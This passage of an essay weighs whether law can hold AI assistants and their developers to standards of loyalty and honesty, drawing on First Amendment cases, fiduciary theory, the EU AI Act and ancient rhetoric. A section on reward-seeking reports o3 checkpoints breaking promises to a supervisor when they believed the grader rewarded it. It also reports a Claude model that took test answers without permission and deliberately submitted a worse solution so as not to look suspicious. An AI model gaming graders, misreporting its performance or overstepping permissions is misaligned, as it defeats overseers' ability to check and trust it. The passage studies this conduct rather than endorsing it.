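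Two days before Conway's order, a state judge in Georgia treated a chatbot's output much like a publisher's. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. OpenAI won, partly because Walters was a public figure and could not show that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. Courts developed that requirement to protect free speech, but the judge did not have to decide whether a model's output counts as speech.

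In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow suing OpenAI has told a federal court the company can't use the First Amendment as a defense. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman who killed her husband at Florida State University.

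That August, a federal court in San Jose ruled in a social media case that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is strongly critical of the decision. The ruling may matter here too, because if other courts followed it, companies would find it harder to claim protection for an algorithm's choice of what to show people. But an assistant writes its own recommendations, so a court could easily treat it differently.

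### The case for protecting AI output

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), from the think tank TechFreedom, makes the fullest argument for protection. It relies first on the rights of listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The readers had rights under the American Constitution even if the foreign governments that sent the propaganda did not. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model can mean anything, because the person reading its answer can learn from it or reject it.

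Barthold also argues that developers are editors because they choose the training data, the model's objectives and what it will refuse to say, much as a newspaper chooses what to print. In 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and people blamed Google because they understood that Google controlled it. The comparison is reasonable, but a developer that claims an assistant's answers as its own editorial work can hardly deny responsibility when those answers mislead someone.

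In a simpler, political argument, Barthold asks readers to imagine the politician they most dislike deciding what every chatbot may say. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a law that lets chatbots recognise only two genders. This is a good reason to distrust government control over an assistant's opinions, but a much weaker objection to a law against secret commissions, which would apply regardless of those opinions.

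Ayres and Balkin answer part of the legal argument by arguing that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They also deny that listeners' rights change the standard. A newspaper that knowingly prints lies about a politician has to pay damages even if its readers enjoy the lies.

This reply is weak because the company behind a program that can't feel fear may still fear liability. Barthold cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a bookseller was convicted over an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because booksellers facing that risk would stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. A developer worried about lawsuits could similarly make its assistant refuse harmless questions, as Greenwood's test model did when asked the value of a used car. But Ayres and Balkin mostly ask for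 reasonable care, which gives developers less to fear than liability for every mistake. And a company that takes a commission on a hotel can't claim that it didn't know about the commission.

Listeners' rights need limits, or companies could use them to challenge almost any regulation. Dobson Santiago would protect the ideas and information in an assistant's answers but not the product's design. An age check is clearly design. But as Dobson Santiago admits, the distinction fails in the cases that matter most, because a chatbot designed to keep a lonely teenager talking does so through what it says.

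### Which duties would survive

A ban on undisclosed payments is probably the duty safest from a free speech challenge. Deceptive advertising has no constitutional protection, and the ban would still let an assistant recommend any hotel. An order to hand over a secret commission takes the company's money but doesn't forbid any speech. Listeners' rights also support this duty, since a traveller can judge a recommendation better if she knows who paid for it. A ban on fully disclosed commissions would be easier to challenge, because the company could argue that it was only publishing honest advertisements.

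Enforcing a company's own promises is also fairly safe under the First Amendment. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source confidentiality and then named him. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the broken promise. This ruling helps Greenwood's proposal to write loyalty into contracts. It may also help fiduciary law, which rests on an undertaking, although a court might hesitate to treat an assistant's friendly manner as a promise.

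Required disclosures are safe if they are short and factual. "This hotel pays us $30" should pass, and so should a notice that the user is talking to AI. Requiring companies to make disputed claims is riskier. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reported. A law that made companion apps warn users that the apps cause loneliness could fail for the same reason. It is uncertain whether courts would uphold an informed consent rule for chatbots, because discussing every reasonable alternative requires judgment as well as facts.

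Standards of competent advice are even more vulnerable to free speech challenges. If AI output is protected speech, most negligence claims over it would probably fail, according to AEI's *Suicides, settlements and unresolved chatbot issues*. That prediction seems too strong for personal advice, since the court in *Chiles* spoke approvingly of malpractice suits, which punish advice that causes injury. A saver's lawsuit over pension advice that lost them money would closely resemble a malpractice suit. A general duty to prevent harm is more vulnerable. Barthold calls it "a duty to censor". In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law that barred social media platforms from using features they know can be harmful, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

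This is a problem for fiduciary law, which doesn't require the client to prove a loss. In *Chiles*, the court valued malpractice suits partly because patients must prove a loss. Lawmakers could respond by requiring proof of harm for claims about the quality of advice, but not for claims to take away unauthorised profits.

Courts would almost certainly strike down rules that favour a viewpoint. A state could not order assistants to support vaccination or oppose abortion, however strong the medical consensus. A ban on all political persuasion by companion apps would treat both sides equally, but it would still restrict political speech, which courts protect most strongly. Developers can adopt such a rule themselves, because the First Amendment limits only the government.

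New York's ban on flattering children is a harder case. It doesn't mention politics, but it lets a chatbot criticise a child's essay while forbidding it to overpraise the essay. In 2017 the Supreme Court held that refusing to register trademarks that disparage people was viewpoint discrimination, and a company could argue that a ban on flattery is too, because it restricts praise instead of disparagement. The state would reply that it is protecting children from a manipulative product. That may not be enough, since in 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

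### The European ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

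European law also protects free expression, but it lets governments restrict speech when the restriction is necessary and proportionate for aims such as protecting health or other people's rights. American judges would probably be more suspicious of a law that depends on deciding which persuasion is manipulative.

The European ban is broader than a fiduciary duty in some respects. It applies without any undertaking or relationship of trust, and it counts harm to people other than the user, so it could protect voters from a deceptive campaign chatbot. It could also cover an assistant that pushed payday loans on someone in financial distress. But the ban requires significant harm, which is a high threshold. Article 5 would not cover a traveller who paid $40 too much for a hotel room, while a duty of loyalty would still require the company to give up its $30 commission.

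## Whether accountability can replace virtue

Lawmakers in Europe and America can forbid a hidden commission, but they can't write down how an assistant should talk to a grieving man about his savings. Quintilian would have left that to the speaker's character. Anyone who wants enforceable duties to replace character altogether has to defend five premises:

1. A persuader's virtue matters only for its effects on other people.
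2. Lawmakers can describe those effects well enough to turn them into duties.
3. Somebody can detect a breach.
4. The sanctions reach someone who is able to change the system.
5. The enforcers are themselves reliable.

If all five are true, users can safely ignore the character of a model and of the people who made it.

### Knaves and devils

The case for replacing virtue with accountability is much older than AI. David Hume's essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* defended the maxim that anyone who designs a government should assume that every man is "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. On this view, people who rely on the goodwill of their rulers have no security.

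Hume thought the maxim was "false in fact" but right for politics, because honour restrains individuals much better than groups. A man who advances his party's interest can count on its approval, and he soon learns to ignore what opponents say. The same could easily happen in an AI company. Engineers who get people to stay longer will probably win praise from their colleagues, even if each of them dislikes flattery.

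In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* that even "a race of devils" could organise a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil sees that everyone needs laws but secretly wants an exemption for himself. The constitution has to set their selfish aims against each other, so that they behave in public as if they had no such aims. A man can then be a good citizen without being a good person. Kant also thought that good morals come from a good constitution, not the other way round.

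AI companies fit this picture imperfectly. Kant's intelligent devils know what they are doing, but a developer may not foresee what its training will produce. A penalty can't deter a harm nobody expected, though it gives the company a reason to test for surprises. The devils also restrain one another because they can hurt one another. A single user can do little to hurt OpenAI, so regulators or competitors have to restrain it.

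### Whether loyalty is a matter of motive

Some scholars of fiduciary law think a fiduciary can take all the right actions and still be disloyal. If so, virtue matters for more than its effects. Lionel Smith argued in 2003 that loyalty depends on motive, so fiduciaries must act in what they believe to be the beneficiary's best interests. He later decided that motive was irrelevant. Matthew Conaglen argues that loyalty depends on conduct. In his account, the rules against conflicts and unauthorised profits protect a fiduciary's other duties, such as giving competent advice, by removing temptations to neglect them.

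Galoob and Leib (2014), in *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations*, argue that conduct alone does not fulfill a fiduciary duty. They imagine a trustee who knows that one of three options is best for her beneficiary and that the other two would do serious harm. She chooses by throwing a dart and happens to hit the best one. Galoob and Leib think nobody can be loyal by accident, whereas a man who promises to pay $5 on Tuesday and does so by mistake has still kept his promise.

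One proposed test looks at how a fiduciary deliberates. The beneficiary's interests must matter to her because they are the beneficiary's, and she must be ready to reconsider if they change. A bored lawyer who is just doing his job can pass this test. A double agent fails it, however well he serves the client he is deceiving, because he cares about that client's interests only as a way of serving somebody else.

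Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, give the real example of Fassihi, a director of a small British software distributor. He urged his managing director to bargain hard with the firm's main supplier while secretly urging the supplier to drop the firm, because he wanted the supplier's business for his own company. Bargaining hard may have been good advice, but few people would call Fassihi loyal. The English Court of Appeal ruled against him in 2004 because he had not told his firm about the scheme.

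A duty of candour was therefore enough to cover Fassihi's conduct. The dartboard is also a weak argument for motive, because the beneficiary can complain that two throws out of three would have hurt her, and a rule could forbid the method whatever the trustee felt. On this reading, motive matters for its effect on other people, since it predicts what a person will do in other cases. So the premise still holds for most advice. It is less convincing for companionship, because the widower with the companion app may want somebody to care about him. No rule about conduct will give him that, and it is unclear whether training could.

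Under Conaglen's view, a court judging an AI company would look at its contracts and payments. The test that Galoob and Leib propose would also require evidence of how the company made its decisions, such as whether anyone asked if longer conversations were good for lonely users, and whether the answer would have changed the product. The requirement that users' interests matter for their own sake is awkward for a business because it may look after users mainly so that they renew their subscriptions. In *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, Galoob and Leib reply to critics who say that paid fiduciaries always have mixed motives. They defend what they call a compatibility account, on which wanting to earn money presumably need not rule out loyalty.

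One practical reason to prefer rules about conduct is that a developer that tried to give a model the feelings of a loyal friend could end up with a flatterer. Andrew Gold, a law professor, warns that loyalty needs limits, and that it is hard to build them into fiduciary law without losing its benefits. His example comes from the television series *Friends*, where a loyal friend is apparently supposed to believe that his out-of-work roommate will get an acting job. Friends may forgive each other for this, but an assistant with the same habit would be sycophantic.

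### What rules leave to judgment

Quintilian would have doubted that anyone could turn good persuasion into a list of duties. Terrill explains that Quintilian's students needed judgment to tell boldness from rashness, because the difference depends on the occasion. Similarly, a rule can require a doctor to tell a smoker the truth about cigarettes, but it can't specify when another warning will only make the patient stop coming.

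In their 2001 book *Virtue Ethics and Professional Roles*, the philosophers Justin Oakley and Dean Cocking argue that good professionals have absorbed an ideal of what their profession is for, such as health in medicine or justice in law. This ideal fills the gap, guiding them even when they aren't thinking about it. Suppose the nurse mentions, while asking about pensions, that her sister is seriously ill. An adviser with the right ideal would notice that the nurse might soon need cash and ask about it. A regulator could add a question about family illness to a checklist, but only after somebody had thought of it.

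Lawyers can reasonably reply that the law has never relied only on checklists. "Reasonable care" and "loyalty" are deliberately vague so that judges can apply them to unforeseen situations. But judges need something to measure conduct against. In medical malpractice cases, they usually use the practice of respectable doctors, who learned their judgment from other doctors. Courts have no comparable group of respected practitioners for AI assistants, unless they borrow the standards of human advisers. Judges also apply the standard months or years after the conversation, while the assistant has to answer the nurse during it.

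Duties can achieve the same effects as virtue in preventing self-dealing and plain falsehood. They are much less effective at securing tact, good timing and attention to what a person hasn't asked. They fail almost completely at choosing which causes to advocate, which even the lawyers' code leaves mostly to conscience.

### Training a good character

Developers already try to supply this judgment through training. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes the character it hopes Claude will have, and it uses the document in training. Anthropic writes that it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, though it lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons. It also asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, which is close to the ideal that Oakley and Cocking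 describe.

Anthropic's constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than Quintilian did, because it rules out even white lies. The standard applies only to Claude's sincere assertions, so Claude may still write a one-sided essay on request. Claude may not manipulate people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Businesses that deploy Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against its users' basic interests.

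OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, relies more on authority. It describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules override a deployer's instructions, which override the user's. It tells models not to flatter users or steer them toward an agenda. The December 2025 version also told models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself or appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality. Unlike Quintilian's orator, who chose his causes, OpenAI's models are meant to leave most such choices to the people instructing them.

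Both documents mix rules with judgment, so they differ in emphasis. Anthropic also asks Claude to place a very high priority on not undermining human oversight, because its attempt to instil good values may have failed without anyone noticing. It hopes that good values will protect people if the training on oversight fails instead. Anthropic evidently doesn't think character can replace outside checks, at least for now.

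A company that trains for goodness also has to decide what goodness is. Budzyńska-Daca (2025), in *Ethos*, reports that when teachers ask students which living speakers meet Quintilian's standard, the answers differ radically by politics and generation. She adds that Romans used "good man" more narrowly, for men of high rank. A duty not to take secret commissions is easier to agree on than an ideal of character, because people with very different values can all see what is wrong with being cheated. But Anthropic and OpenAI still have to choose some character for their models, because any model that talks to people will have habits of some kind.

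The larger problem is that users can't check whether the training worked, and publishing an ideal doesn't make the company answerable for reaching it.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Good behaviour during training does not prove good character. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does what its developers intend and one that only pursues a high score will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

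Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to its supervisor.

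| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version behaved much like Hume's knave. It kept its promises more often than the earlier version when it believed honesty was to its advantage, but usually broke them when it believed dishonesty was. This supports Hume up to a point, because someone who controls the rewards can get honest conduct from a model that doesn't value honesty. But the rewards have to be right, and the model has to believe somebody is checking.

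The method seems sound. When the researchers tried it on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, it generally identified which group each had been trained to please. But the tests covered only coding tasks, and the models had not had the safety training that OpenAI gives its products, so the experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT breaks promises to its users.

An audit of a model's answers can mislead. A model that tries to satisfy whoever is scoring it may pass a test of loyalty and then act differently with an ordinary user. If the company retrains it after a failed test, the model may learn only what inspectors look for. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that got hold of a test's answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".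 A company that tries to train good character can still end up with a model that games its tests.

A model can't game the company's payment records in this way. So somebody is most likely to detect a breach when it involves self-dealing by the company, and least likely when it involves the quality of a private conversation.

The experiment also bears on the dispute about motive. Galoob and Leib quote Smith's remark that other people's motives are "inscrutable at the best of times", which is a strong reason to judge trustees by their conduct. Researchers can make two copies of a model and change one belief in each, which nobody can do with a trustee, so they can begin to test whether the model serves users for their own sake or for the grader's approval. Developers could use such tests now, though courts are a long way from doing so.

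### Fines that made parents later

Even when a sanction reaches the right company, it may not have the intended effect. Samuel Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, reviewed 41 experiments on incentives. He argues that rules designed for selfish people can make people more selfish, an effect economists call crowding out good motives.

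His best-known example comes from six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When the centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, parents were late twice as often. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the lateness continued. Parents had apparently felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

In another experiment, people in rural Colombia played a game about how much to take from a shared forest. At first they took less than pure self-interest would suggest. Some groups then faced fines for taking too much, but the fines were too small to make restraint profitable. Players in these groups held back for a couple of rounds, then became almost entirely selfish. In other groups, players could talk to each other but faced no fines and could not make binding promises. These groups took less than before.

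If crowding out affects AI companies, weak penalties could be worse than none. A company that forfeits its commission only when caught may treat the repayment as a business cost, as the Haifa parents did. Engineers who used to ask whether a feature was good for users might start asking whether the legal department had approved it. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which the damage could persist after the incentives ended, so repealing a bad rule might not restore the old habits.

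Bowles does not conclude that sanctions always backfire. In one experiment, a threatened fine reduced what people gave back to an investor by 38% when the investor demanded most of the gains, but by only 8% when the demand was fair. In another, Japanese students cooperated more once they knew that non-cooperators would be punished, although their own incentives had not changed. They seem to have been willing to cooperate as long as nobody could take advantage of them. Similarly, a developer that would like to do without engagement metrics may be willing to do so as long as its competitors cannot take advantage of it.

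Deborah DeMott, in *The Domains of Loyalty*, argues that fiduciary law mostly strengthens good motives. Fiduciaries choose their role, and judges describe their breaches with words such as "betrayal", which express disapproval, whereas a fine might only set a price on the breach. This is a good reason to keep the moral language that Herschell thought unnecessary. Her argument rests more on the nature of fiduciary relationships than on experiments with trustees or advisers, but the annuity studies, in which legal duties improved advice, also lend it some support.

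DeMott also reports findings that should worry anyone drafting a law for AI companies. In laboratory studies, Hajin Kim found that companies get less credit for good conduct once the law requires it, and that the force of the law did not make up for the lost credit. Anthropic now gains some goodwill by refusing advertisements, and it would gain less if every company had to refuse them. A study by Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck suggests that half-hearted enforcement can be the worst kind, because it reassures people enough that they drop their guard but doesn't deter the dishonest, who then prosper. A law that called AI companies fiduciaries but rarely punished them could have this effect on users.

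A company has less goodwill to lose than a parent does, because companies already work for money, but the people inside it can still have goodwill to lose. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a review of 40 years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while interest in the work itself better predicted how well they did it. An auditor can count how many tests a safety team runs, but the value of the tests depends on whether the team wants to find problems.

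Crowding out works differently in a model than in people, if it happens at all. Bowles thinks that people sometimes resent control or take a fine as a sign of distrust, and there is little reason to assume that a language model does either. He also describes incentives that change what people want over the long term, which is closer to how training shapes a model's dispositions. The nearest evidence, the o3 experiment, shows a model becoming more sensitive to its grader as training went on, but not that the model valued honesty at first and then stopped.

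Anthropic describes a similar worry in its constitution, using the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might generalise from this that it should protect itself before it helps anyone. A company could easily cause this by reacting to a lawsuit with a crude rule. Because the law punishes only the company, its effect on the model depends on how the company turns its legal duties into training. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by penalising companies for what they earn and conceal, and by not regulating how ordinary advice is worded.

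### Who checks the enforcers

Somebody has to enforce the duties, and the enforcers may be lazy, biased or open to influence. An auditor that depends on AI companies for work has a reason to be lenient. A state attorney general who wants to win the next election has a reason to prefer cases about children to cases about $2 losses. Developers and auditors also use AI models to grade other models, so some of the enforcers may be models that have themselves learned to please graders.

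Hume faced this difficulty with the British constitution. He thought the House of Commons could take all the Crown's powers because it controlled the money, but that it held back because the Crown had so many jobs to hand out that most members would lose by such a move. He added that the Crown could always carry a vote when it had help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house". So although Hume defended the knave maxim, he was counting on some members not to be knaves.

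The best reply is that no one has to be in charge of all the others. Insurers, competitors, journalists, regulators and users' lawyers all want different things, and each can expose the others' failures. This is Kant's solution applied to enforcement, and it should work fairly well for large scandals. It works less well when the evidence is inside the company and outsiders don't know where to look. Exposure then depends largely on an employee who will risk losing a job to speak up, usually for no reward. A law can protect that employee from retaliation, but it can't make anyone willing to come forward.

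### Athens and Rome used both

Ancient cities relied on both character and accountability. Aeschines, an Athenian politician, described the rules on character in a speech of about 345 BC. A man could not address the assembly if he had beaten his parents or refused to support them, avoided military service or thrown away his shield, prostituted himself, or squandered his inheritance. According to Aeschines, the lawmaker believed that a man who ran his own house badly would run the city badly too, and that an audience would benefit from a good man's words, even if clumsy, but not from a bad man's, however well spoken.

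This law let any citizen challenge a speaker, so enforcement didn't depend on a few people, but citizens could also use it against political opponents. Aeschines used it against Timarchus, who was preparing to prosecute him over an embassy to Philip of Macedon. Aeschines had little direct evidence for his main charge, prostitution, and relied heavily on gossip, but he won, and Timarchus lost the right to speak. A public test of AI developers' private character would probably lead to the same abuse.

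Athens also had a law that let citizens prosecute a speaker who took money and failed to give the people the best advice. The orator Hyperides quotes it in *For Euxenippus*, a speech from around 330 BC. He argued that the law should apply only to regular speakers, because they received the honours and profits of public life. His client was a private citizen whom the assembly had sent to sleep in a temple and report his dream. The principle that those who profit should be liable is a good one for AI companies too. But an Athenian prosecutor apparently had to show that the paid advice was also bad, which fiduciary law does not require.

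The lex Cincia of 204 BC forbade Roman advocates to accept payment for pleading a case. Cato, who held that an orator must be a good man, cited this law with approval in a speech that the historian Livy gives him. So, at least in Livy's version, Cato did not think that an orator's goodness made laws on payment unnecessary.

The law originally carried no penalty, and advocates widely ignored it. Augustus later ordered those who broke it to repay four times what they had received. In AD 47 a Roman knight named Samius killed himself after paying an advocate 400,000 sesterces and discovering that the man was working with the other side. Some senators demanded that the emperor Claudius enforce the old ban, while advocates protested that they had to earn a living. Claudius compromised by allowing fees of up to 10,000 sesterces. About fifty years later, in his chapter on fees, Quintilian asked advocates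 to show a restraint that no court would enforce, even when their fees were within the legal limit.
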